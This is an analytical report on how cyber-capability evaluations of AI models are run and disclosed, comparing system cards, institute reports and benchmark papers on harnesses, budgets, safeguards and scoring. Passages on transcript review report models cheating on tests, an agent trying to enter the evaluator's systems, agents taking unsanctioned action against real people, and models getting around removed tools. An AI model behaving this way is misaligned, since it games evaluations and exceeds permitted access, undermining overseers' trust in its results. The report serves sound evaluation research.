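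If the model gives up early in the plain condition, the run ends. In the other condition, which Anthropic calls AutoNudge, the harness instead adds a message urging the model to keep trying. The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show the effect of this one small difference.

| Model | Average signs of progress, plain (of 16) | Average signs of progress, AutoNudge (of 16) | Full exploits in 410 runs |
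|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.62 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 11.80 | 12.61 | 222 |

The nudge raised the average by about 5% for Opus 5 and 7% for Mythos 5.1. These gains are modest, but publishers seldom report the effect of a single elicitation technique. They also show roughly how much lower a tester's average on this benchmark would have been without such a prompt.

The table also lets a reader compare Anthropic's newest result here with Astra's 100%. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 54% of its runs. If it had the same 54% chance on every flaw, five attempts would produce at least one full exploit about 98% of the time. The real figure would be lower, as AISI's measured pass@5 was for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but Mythos 5.1 might still come close to Astra under OpenAI's scoring rule. The published figures are not enough to tell which model exploits V8 more reliably,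 and comparing 54% directly with 100% suggests a far larger gap than the evidence supports.

Anthropic also publishes Cap%, which looks like the score OpenAI reports. Anthropic calculates it from three randomly chosen trials per flaw, while OpenAI uses all five attempts. Opus 5 had a Cap% of 70 in the AutoNudge condition, although its average run captured only 63% of the 16 signs. Including two more trials per flaw could only have raised its Cap% or left it unchanged. A leaderboard that put Anthropic's 70 next to OpenAI's 100 would be comparing different measurements, although both companies describe their rule accurately. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic cautions that its results may not be directly comparable to public leaderboard entries.

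### Different budgets on ExploitGym

On ExploitGym, Anthropic capped time instead of tokens. It gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 two hours per challenge in one set of runs and six in another, so readers can see whether extra time still helps. But converting hours to tokens requires knowing the model's speed. A fast model gets more done in two hours than a slow one, even if both reason equally well per token. Readers therefore cannot directly compare Anthropic's ExploitGym results with OpenAI's.

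ExploitGym can also run with the target's standard defences on or off. These include randomising where a program sits in memory, so that an attacker cannot guess useful addresses. Switching the defences off makes most exploits much easier to write. Anthropic explains this option in both of its cards but does not state which setting it used.

A phrase in the Opus 5 card makes this more confusing. Anthropic writes under its ExploitGym chart that it ran the test "with our default security mitigations turned off". This almost certainly means the filters that block harmful requests to Claude, because the same phrase appears under other charts where the targets have no mitigations to turn off. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean the target's defences.

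Anthropic also checks successes in an unusual way. A model sometimes breaks in through a different flaw from the one it was given, so the benchmark uses an AI judge to decide whether each successful exploit used the intended flaw. Anthropic discloses that the judge is always the model under test. It notes that the judging method has been validated against runs that experts had checked. That validation supports the method in general but does not show that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 judge equally strictly, and a model that judged leniently would raise its own score.

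The reported size of ExploitGym varies, so any figure for it needs a date. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post on ExploitBench and ExploitGym that ExploitGym had been applied to 898 flaws, but all three system cards give 869. OpenAI identifies the version it used as "v1", while Anthropic doesn't name a version.

### Browser exploits with and without the browser

Anthropic's Firefox test shows how disclosure can prevent a wrong conclusion. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%), up from 52.4% for Opus 5. Without details of the test, a reader might compare this with Astra's 41 hours of work to break one browser and wrongly conclude that Anthropic's model did far better.

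But the setups are very different. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found in an old version of Firefox. It ran the attack against the JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that normally confines each browser process. Astra had to find its own flaws and break out of a complete, current browser. Both companies describe these conditions, so readers can see that the 98% measures a narrower skill. Anthropic gives the number of Firefox trials but not the time, turn or token limits for each one.

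Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test requires more discovery, since the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without clues about where to look, then take the attack as far as it can. Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, full control over what the program does next, on 17 of roughly 830 entry points, compared with 4 for Opus 5. The two models were about equal at finding flaws of any kind. Anthropic gives neither a budget nor a number of attempts. It describes the same counts as "targets" in the July card and partly as "trials" in the September one, which may mean that each target got a single trial, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

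In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also reports results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench and names the nine challenges it used. It writes that Opus 5 "completed 33.7% of all challenges". A model cannot complete 33.7% of nine challenges, so this must be an average success rate over repeated attempts, as the chart caption suggests. Anthropic does not state the number of attempts. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% on ten challenges. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different testers and slightly different task sets.

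### Anthropic's model variants

Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about which model it tested. Its September card states, before the first cyber result, that every score comes from Mythos 5.1, run through the developer API with safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in their safeguards.

Anthropic publishes no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1 because its filters consistently blocked the model across all the cyber tests. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs on cyber tasks almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does. This is useful for knowing what the public can do with the product, but it also means a score with safeguards on can go out of date even if the model's skill doesn't change. For instance, Fable 5.2 blocked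 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong.

Refusals may have lowered the scores even in tests run with "safeguards off". The filters are separate software that watches the conversation, so switching them off does not remove the model's refusal training. Anthropic also has helpful-only versions of its models, and it used one of Opus 5 in a test of automated influence campaigns. It does not mention using one in the cyber tests or report how often the models refused. Refusals could have had little effect on the Firefox test, where Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98% of the time, but a count of refusals would be easy to add for the harder tests.

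Near the front of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that its evaluations use the final model with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. In the ExploitBench section, however, it writes that safeguards are off "as elsewhere in this card". Each cyber chart or description makes the actual condition reasonably clear, but a reader who relied on the general statement would get the condition wrong.

### A plain harness and a claim about limits

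A standard harness suits Anthropic's comparisons between its own models. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both run in the benchmark's harness with the same 300 turns, the difference between 99 and 222 full exploits is mostly due to the models.

Anthropic also uses the cyber tests to place Mythos 5.1 in a risk tier of its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive techniques. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says that the model is getting closer to Tier 2 but that the company has yet to see novel offensive capability.

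This claim is about the model's limits, so unlike OpenAI's Critical claim, which only required finding a success, it needs a strongest-effort test. Anthropic has to give readers reason to think that a harder search would not have succeeded. Yet ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test all start from known flaws, the longest ExploitGym runs lasted six hours, and the ExploitBench harness is the one that every other tester can download. Anthropic describes nothing comparable to two days of work with dozens of subagents against current software. Mythos 5.1 might also have failed under those conditions, but readers can't tell from the published tests.

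The tier matters less in practice than this might suggest. Anthropic decided that the scores were strong enough to justify extra blocks on offensive use in Fable 5.1 anyway, and it restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The worry applies more to future decisions, when a company might cite the same kind of test as a reason not to add a safeguard.

### The three cards by field

The table applies the eight fields to the companies' own cyber tests. "Partly stated" means the card gives the information for only some tests, or only in general terms.

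| Field | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness name and version | Partly stated: Codex for the expert-led test, no version number | Partly stated: benchmark authors' harness for ExploitBench, with changes listed | Partly stated: benchmark authors' harness for ExploitBench |
| Tool list | Partly stated: examples of tools for the expert-led test and ExploitBench | Partly stated: files and environments described, few tools named | Partly stated: files and environments described, few tools named |
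| Internet access | Partly stated: web access for experts' test, ExploitGym offline | Absent | Absent |
| Budget and attempts | Partly stated: attempts for two benchmarks, hours to success; no size for ExploitGym's token cap | Partly stated: full for ExploitBench, hours for ExploitGym; nothing for OSS-Fuzz | Partly stated: turns and trials for ExploitBench, hours for ExploitGym; nothing for OSS-Fuzz |
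| Model variant and safeguards | Absent | Stated: final version, safeguards off | Stated: Mythos 5.1, safeguards off |
| Scoring rule | Stated, with some ambiguity about pass@4 | Stated, including the choice of judge | Stated, including the choice of judge |
| Elicitation work done | Partly stated: general remarks for all risk areas | Partly stated: effect of AutoNudge, no custom harness | Partly stated: effect of AutoNudge |
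| Reason given for anything withheld | Stated for product names and exploit details; none for missing budgets | Partly stated: CyScenarioBench tasks stay private to avoid contamination | Absent |

All three cards are most complete on the scoring rule, which a company can usually copy from the benchmark's documentation. They are least complete on internet access and elicitation, which depend on the company's own decisions. Neither company states how many people worked on elicitation, how long they spent, or which approaches they tried and dropped.

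### Changes between cards

OpenAI's reporting has become more specific since its o3 card of April 2025, which had an ambiguous pass@12 rule. The Astra card explains the ExploitBench rule in enough detail for a reader to calculate the lowest success rate it allows. It also reports token use on several tests and gives a concrete example of contamination. OpenAI keeps a change log for the card. On 22 September, for instance, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. None of the changes logged in September concerns the cyber scores.

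OpenAI has improved how it measures cyber capabilities, but each change makes new results less comparable with earlier ones. It retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because recent models had saturated them, so no single test can be used to compare models from o3 through Astra. After the GPT-5.6 Sol card, it also changed the ExploitBench scoring and its own test infrastructure. It acknowledges that these changes raise scores slightly but does not state by how much. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, it replaced the public grader with a better one after finding that the original made mistakes, and it told the benchmark's maintainer about the fix.

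Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 omits the 12-hour limit, the 30-minute limit on tool calls and the statement about custom harnesses, all of which are in its July card for Opus 5. Both cards report the 300 turns and the use of the authors' harness. The September card states more clearly which model took the tests, and it gives the total of 410 runs, which readers of the July card had to work out.

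Independent cyber results have also become less common in system cards. The GPT-5.5 card included AISI's success rates with their margins of error. The Opus 5 card reproduces AISI's findings from three cyber ranges word for word, along with the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt and AISI's warning that it had tested early checkpoints. OpenAI's Astra card covers only one outside tester of cyber capabilities, Irregular, and mentions AISI in a section about monitoring the model's reasoning. The cyber capability section of the Mythos 5.1 card has no outside results.

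## What government institutes reveal

Government institutes also publish their own results, and how much they disclose about the setup depends on the kind of document. Publications about testing methods tend to describe the setup in detail but leave the models unnamed. Reports on named models, often published within weeks of a model's release, give much less detail about how the institute ran the model.

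### A detailed study of unnamed models

AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (October 2025) describes a harness in unusual detail. It analyses 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Each transcript logs the instructions for one attempt, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the results.

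The harness followed ReAct, a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. AISI's diagrams of the message order include two details that a publisher could easily leave out. The harness did not pass the model's hidden reasoning back to it at the next step, and if the model replied without calling a tool, the harness automatically told it to continue.

The model had five tools: Python, a Bash shell, a disassembler, a decompiler (which tries to reconstruct source code from a compiled program) and a tool for submitting flags. It could access a list of approved websites and submit an unlimited number of flags. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window. Ending attempts when the context window was full implies that the harness had no compaction. OpenAI later found that a lack of compaction can lower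 some models' scores.

AISI describes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each attempt, but does not print it. AISI reports that the prompt is 144 words long and tells the model, among other things, to work without input from a user and to be creative and tenacious.

AISI identifies the nine models only as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with the letter marking the developer, and says that all were publicly released between February 2024 and May 2025. In about 30% of its attempts, B4 did almost nothing but refuse. It typically typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused, and that B4's true pass rate might be much higher. Because the models are not named, someone who sees a low cyber score for one of them elsewhere can't tell whether this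 warning applies.

AISI also found that a stated setting may not describe what happened. It set reasoning effort to "high" for every reasoning model, but developer A's models used hardly any of their reasoning tokens. Reporting only the setting would have been accurate but misleading about how much reasoning those models did.

### The cyber-range paper

AISI's early 2026 paper on its cyber ranges, which covers seven models on two ranges, is closer to a complete record. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused its data, describe the harness as a standard ReAct-style agent with the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking software, and other cyber tools. Runs could use up to 100 million tokens, and the harness compacted the conversation. The paper also names models and includes detailed cost and timing data. Bowley (2026) uses that data and the paper's results for Opus 4.6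 in a commentator's blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*

The Claude Opus 5 card's section on AISI's findings gives only the token budget and the warning about early checkpoints. To learn about the harness and tools, readers have to find the range paper and assume that AISI still used the same ones. AISI's own posts about Mythos Preview and its newer checkpoint also refer readers to the paper for details of the ranges. This avoids repetition, but it works only if the setup stays the same or AISI announces the changes.

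Readers can't assume that the internet access described in one AISI document applies to another. In the transcript study, models could reach only approved sites. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes testing models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In July 2026, agents in one such test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations. The same tasks may therefore have run under at least two internet policies.

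### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic public record of how settings affect cyber scores. It reports tests by institutes in eight countries and the European Commission. AISI led the cyber part, working with the EU AI Office and Australia. They used capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench (40) and InterCode (79), and CAISI's public code for Cybench.

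The baseline was ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, access to Bash and Python, and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). The testers then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | What the testers tried | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F barely changed |
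| Token limit | 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five |
| Prompt | Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect; averages on InterCode fell by up to six points |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no Bash tools | No significant effect overall; Model E struggled more without Bash |

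The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any of these settings did. With one of the baseline prompts, for example, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its InterCode attempts and 10.5% of its Cybench attempts.

These results don't show that tools hardly matter, because the testers removed only the model's direct access to a tool and left the program installed. The models soon got around the restriction by running Bash commands from inside a Python script or starting Python from Bash. Seah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest removing the programs altogether in future tests.

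The stated tool list is also incomplete. The baseline description mentions Bash and Python, but the results show that the models also had a text editor and a tool for giving up. Model F used the latter to abandon about 40% of its failed baseline attempts, often long before it ran out of tokens. AISI's transcript study used a harness that told models to carry on, so the same model might have scored higher there. The stated tool list gives readers no reason to suspect this.

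The baseline doesn't mention internet access either, though access probably affected the scores. An automated scan flagged failed internet connections in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks. In one task that neither model ever solved, the agent couldn't download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. Another task's prompt named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. To their credit, Seah and colleagues published these problems and warn that they may have lowered the success rates.

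Here too, the models are unnamed. The report describes them only as two open models, E and F, which makes its findings hard to apply. Both stopped gaining from extra tokens before they had used a million. Later models kept improving up to 50 million tokens on AISI's tasks, so the finding probably applies only to weaker models, but readers can't tell which ones without knowing how capable E and F were.

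Identifying models only by letter also makes errors harder to catch. In the detailed results, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is largely unaffected, but the list of key findings swaps the two. Two separate analyses in the report support the detailed version, so the summary is almost certainly wrong. If the report had named the models, their developers or users might have noticed the mistake.

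### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI names the models it reports on. The institute changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) not long before FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) came out in late October. Its most recent full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), came out in July and covers an open-weight Chinese model.

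CAISI reports that it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, in a compressed version that Z.ai also seems to serve to users. To check this setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, though neither is a cyber score. CAISI also separates results with and without developers' filters more clearly than most publishers do. For the American models in the comparison, it switched off the filters that developers run around the model but left the refusal training in place. It separately tested the public versions, with the filters on, to see how far each would go in helping to write exploits.

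CAISI describes the harness well. It used Inspect's standard ReAct agent. For ExploitBench, it adjusted the agent to match the official harness, allowed 300 messages per task and turned on the AutoNudge prompts.

The budget for CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, is harder to interpret. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens, which it calculates as:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

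A harness sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so the total input soon far exceeds the new text. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens, reads 800,000 new ones and receives 20 million in total. Its weighted count is 300,000 + 184,000 + 400,000 = 884,000, which is within CAISI's limit. The formula would allow at most 50 million input tokens, even if the model wrote nothing. If AISI counted repeated input in full in its transcript study, CAISI's budget was probably larger, even though AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is nominally two and a half times as high. CAISI published the formula's weights, so anyone with a log of a run can calculate its weighted count.

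CAISI's text doesn't state which tools the model had in the cyber tests or how many attempts it got at each task. The number of attempts is the more serious gap. CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 57.2%, where the score is the percentage of available signs of progress that the model captured. CAISI may have pooled several attempts, as OpenAI did for Astra, or averaged them. The ranking would probably be the same either way, but readers can't reliably compare the scores with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

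The report discloses more about elicitation in mathematics than in hacking. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The report also notes that CAISI's scores on a software-engineering benchmark tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in the prompt, harness and token budget. It makes no similar comment about the cyber scores, although CAISI uses them to conclude that GLM-5.2 is about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6.

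### Quick comparisons of open models

In July 2026, both institutes also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model. In early December, it was still the newest report on a named model in NIST's list of AI news.

In the range test, Kimi K3 had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once. The note compares this with an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name. It also does not describe the harness or the tools.

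The two institutes give GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI had published 21.4% about two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If both scores have a similar error, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in twenty. The institutes may have changed the harness or run more attempts, or the gap may be luck. A sentence about the setup would have shown which. The gap is about a third of the eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 that the institutes report for Kimi K3, which scored 32%.

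AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives more detail. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 of its 96 short tasks, with five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, and ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. It concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI is unusually frank about elicitation, saying that it didn't pursue "specific elicitation or optimisations" and that the setup probably underestimates the open models slightly.

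AISI presents the gap of 4 to 7 months between open and closed models as the time defenders have before criminals can download models with similar skills. If better elicitation would have raised the open models' scores, defenders have less time than that. However, AISI found that the closed comparison models stayed the same when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, which makes it less likely that the small budget produced the result.

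AISI also reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, and that a few repeat attempts were enough to get around this, so "five attempts" is not quite accurate for every task. It reports that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same token limit thus cost about 70 times as much for Opus as for DeepSeek.

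The table compares five of these documents by field.

| Field | AISI transcript study | Joint exercise, Seah and colleagues | GLM-5.2 report, CAISI | Open-model post, AISI | Kimi K3 note, UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Described in detail | Partly: public code for Cybench | Inspect's ReAct agent, adjusted for ExploitBench | Absent | Absent |
| Tool list | Five tools | Bash and Python; others appear in the results | Absent for cyber tests | Absent | Absent |
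| Internet access | Approved sites | Absent from the baseline | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Budget and attempts | 2.5 million tokens, ten attempts | 2.5 or 5 million tokens, ten attempts | Budgets stated, attempts absent | Both stated | Both stated for the range only |
| Model variant and safeguards | Names hidden | Names hidden | Stated | Named; nothing on closed models' filters | Named; filters off for U.S. models |
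| Scoring rule | Pass@10 | Average success rate | Stated, unclear on repeated attempts | Average success rate; steps completed | Steps completed; ExploitBench score |
| Elicitation work | Faults listed, none fixed | Effects of five settings | AutoNudge on, effect not measured | States that there was no specific work | Absent |
| Reason for withholding | Stated for the system prompt | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

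### Transcript review and excluded runs

A model may also succeed by cheating, for example by finding the answer online. If an evaluator discovers this, the way they count the run affects the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts but cheats in ten of those 40. The score is 40% if the evaluator counts the ten as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 33% if the evaluator drops them.

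In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, published the results for each benchmark. In at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, models cheated successfully by searching the internet for flags and walkthroughs. The figure was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

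CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* encourages evaluators to share information about their review methods when they report results. Ideally, they would publish the transcripts, or those from a representative subset of tasks. If they can't, CAISI suggests they describe the test configuration and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating and other problems.

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify the setting, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. For cyber tests, CAISI decided to let models install software and visit approved sites.

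AISI similarly recommended in its transcript study that evaluators report the results of their integrity checks. Neither institute does this routinely. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and the joint note on Kimi K3 do not describe how anyone reviewed the transcripts, although the institutes may well have reviewed them.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, is about the review process itself. Every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran 475 tests on each of five models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be 67 of the 475 tests.

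AISI explains that it counted prohibited actions by having a language model flag them in each run. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had already identified. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. AISI also states that it did not prompt any model to cheat.

AISI gives much less detail about the setup of the tests. It omits the harness, the tools and the token budget, although these must affect the rates. A model without internet access, for instance, can't search for solutions online. AISI mentions that one evaluation was accidentally impossible to solve, and that the model in it tried to get into AISI's systems through an outside service. It doesn't state whether the analysis includes runs from that evaluation.

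AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and believes that no model has cheated without AISI catching it. This is reassuring about past scores, but AISI doesn't state how many successes it removed, or whether it counted them as failures or dropped them. The 14.1% figure isn't the number removed, because it covers attempts to cheat, many of which presumably failed.

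### What the institutes say they can't publish

AISI withholds its system prompt because of what it calls a small risk that publication would make its future evaluations less valid. It makes sense to keep the tasks private for the same reason. AISI printed two invented task prompts in place of real ones, which show the style of the instructions without creating that risk. CAISI similarly suggests publishing data on some tasks and withholding the rest.

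CAISI also mentions commercial secrecy as a reason evaluators may be unable to share transcripts. Developers give institutes early checkpoints and versions without filters, and decide how much access to give. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its cheating analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and the testers in the joint exercise had time for only two variations of the prompt and of the tools.

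These reasons don't explain every omission. Commercial secrecy could explain withholding an unreleased model's name, but the nine models in the transcript study were public, and anyone could download the two in the joint exercise. Seah and colleagues write that model capabilities were not the main focus of the exercise. That is a reason not to rank the models, but a weak reason not to name them. Perhaps the institutes wanted to avoid embarrassing developers whose cooperation they need, although neither document gives this as a reason.

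Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for missing tool lists and attempt counts. ExploitBench is public, and CAISI could state how many times it ran the test for each of the 41 flaws without revealing a task or a developer's secret.

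## What contractors, benchmark authors and research papers reveal

OpenAI's card for Astra leaves out the harness and budget that Irregular used in its outside tests. Irregular's own published report on those tests, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, omits them too.

### Irregular's report on Astra

Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 63% to Sol's 14% on the challenges Irregular predicted to be Easy, 30% to 15% on Medium ones and 39% to 17% on Hard ones. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

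Oddly, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular assigns the difficulty bands before any model runs, so "Hard" is a prediction, and Irregular cautioned when it introduced FrontierCyber that a single prediction can be inaccurate.

Irregular's report has a "Testing Configuration" section, but it describes only the test suites. Of the eight fields, the report leaves out the harness, the tool list, internet access, the budget and attempts, any safeguards on the model, and the elicitation work. OpenAI's card supplies one of these: the tests ran without public internet access. Irregular explains that it withholds technical details of the flaws Astra found because those flaws may still be present in deployed systems, but it gives no reason for leaving out the settings.

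Irregular says every FrontierCyber challenge has a fixed configuration that includes the model's tools and its time or token budget. It has promised a fuller report on the challenges and scoring.

If Irregular ran each of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios equally often, the 59% average score implies that it probably made at least seven attempts per scenario, because no smaller number gives an average that rounds to 59%. Five attempts each, for example, would make 50 in total, so the average could be 58% or 60% but not 59%. This inference doesn't work for FrontierCyber, where "solved" could mean one success in a single attempt or one in twenty.

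The harness is just as unclear. In an earlier report, Irregular labelled its FrontierCyber results for Sol "best-harness success rates". It doesn't use that label in the Astra report, so readers can't tell whether 86 and 34 are also the best of several harnesses.

Irregular wants models compared on FrontierCyber to run on the same snapshot (a frozen version of the benchmark) at the same time, with the date reported. This is sensible because the targets are real products, and a flaw that nobody knew about in June may have a public write-up by September. Irregular confirms that Astra and Sol ran on the same snapshot but gives no dates. If it reused older results for Sol, Astra may have had an advantage, though probably a small one, because without internet access a new write-up could help Astra only if it was in the training data.

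Irregular does disclose settings that limit what a result means. Astra wrote an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, and Irregular notes that it switched off the browser's content sandbox for this challenge. A real attacker would normally need another flaw to escape the sandbox. Without this note, most readers would have assumed the sandbox was on, because Irregular presents FrontierCyber as a test on systems that keep their defences.

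### The cost of successful runs

On cost, Irregular says only that Astra's successful runs would have been "substantially less expensive" than Sol's if both models had the same price per token. In other words, Astra used fewer tokens when it succeeded. Irregular gives no figure and leaves out the failed runs, which an attacker also has to pay for.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, publish both kinds of cost, so their data show how much the failed runs can matter. GPT-5.5's successful runs on ExploitGym cost $22.99 on average. Its average over all 898 tasks was $34.55, and it succeeded on 120 of them:

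cost per success = 898 × $34.55 / 120 ≈ $259

This is about eleven times the cost of a successful run. Astra failed less often than Sol, so its advantage in cost per success is probably larger than its advantage on successful runs alone. Irregular did publish a figure for the change in cost per success when it tested GPT-5.5.

### ExploitBench's published setup

Academic benchmark authors tend to disclose more. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) prints the full prompt and lists all six tools: one that gives the model its task, one that runs shell commands, three that handle files, and one that grades an exploit. The model can call the grader any number of times, and each call shows which of the 16 signs of progress it has achieved. Most system cards make it hard to tell whether the model got feedback like this as it worked.

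Lee and Brumley also explain why they set their budget at 300 turns instead of limiting money or time. They rejected a spending cap because prices differ by an order of magnitude between models, and a time cap because some developers' servers are slow. They define a turn as one round of thinking plus one tool call, which they consider the same unit of effort for every model.

The printed prompt complicates this definition by telling models to make several tool calls in parallel within one response wherever they can. If the harness counts such a response as one turn, a model that batches its commands gets more done in 300 turns than one that doesn't. Lee and Brumley also report that tokens per turn vary about threefold between models. A turn cap therefore favors models that write more per turn, much as a spending cap favors cheaper models.

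In the paper, Lee and Brumley don't state the models' exact checkpoints or reasoning effort, or whether the test machine could reach the internet. Internet access matters most because the flaws are old and some have public write-ups. Lee and Brumley have released their code and the transcripts for the publicly available models, so readers may be able to recover some of the missing settings. They have not released the transcripts for Mythos Preview.

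They report checking "the 615 primary-arm runs" for cheating, meaning the runs in their plain harness. But nine models with three attempts at each of 41 flaws make 1,107 such runs. The figure of 615 would fit five models, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The paper doesn't make clear whether anyone checked the other 492 runs.

### GPT-5.5 and the Codex harness

Lee and Brumley tested every model both in the plain harness and with automatic nudges. These tell a model to submit something if it has gone 50 turns without calling the grader, to consolidate its progress when it has used three quarters of its budget, and to continue if it stops early. They also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws GPT-5.5 exploited to each level in at least one of three attempts.

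| Harness | Controlled V8's memory inside its sandbox | Full code execution | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain with nudges | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |

On one flaw, GPT-5.5 achieved every sign of progress except the last in the plain harness. In Codex, it achieved the last one as well, in a run that cost $17.80. That figure understates the cost of getting an exploit, because the 123 attempts (three at each of 41 flaws) cost about $1,230 at $10 each and produced full code execution on only one flaw.

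A week later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, gave a different number: only one model besides Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution, on 2 of the 41 flaws and "only using a proprietary scaffold". The paper doesn't name the model, but Bugcrowd, where Brumley works, credits GPT-5.5 with two.

The second success probably comes from a test that isn't in the paper. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the public leaderboard and lists GPT-5.5's two successes among the nudged results. Lee and Brumley's paper has no test that combines Codex with nudges, so the leaderboard may include a later one. The Decoder also calls the nudges "human hints", which implies that people helped the models, but the harness sends them automatically.

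Whether to discount GPT-5.5's result in the proprietary Codex harness depends on the claim. A same-settings comparison can fairly exclude it, because the Claude models ran in the plain harness. But the Codex result is better evidence of what attackers could do with GPT-5.5, since, as Lee and Brumley point out, attackers can use Codex too. They didn't test any Claude model in Anthropic's own harness, so the benchmark doesn't show how much that harness would have helped.

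Nudges did not help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled memory inside the sandbox on 16 flaws without nudges and on 8 with them. Part of the drop came from failed calls to the model, which became about three times as common with nudges and ended some runs early. An institute that tested Gemini only with nudges would have recorded half the score it reached without them.

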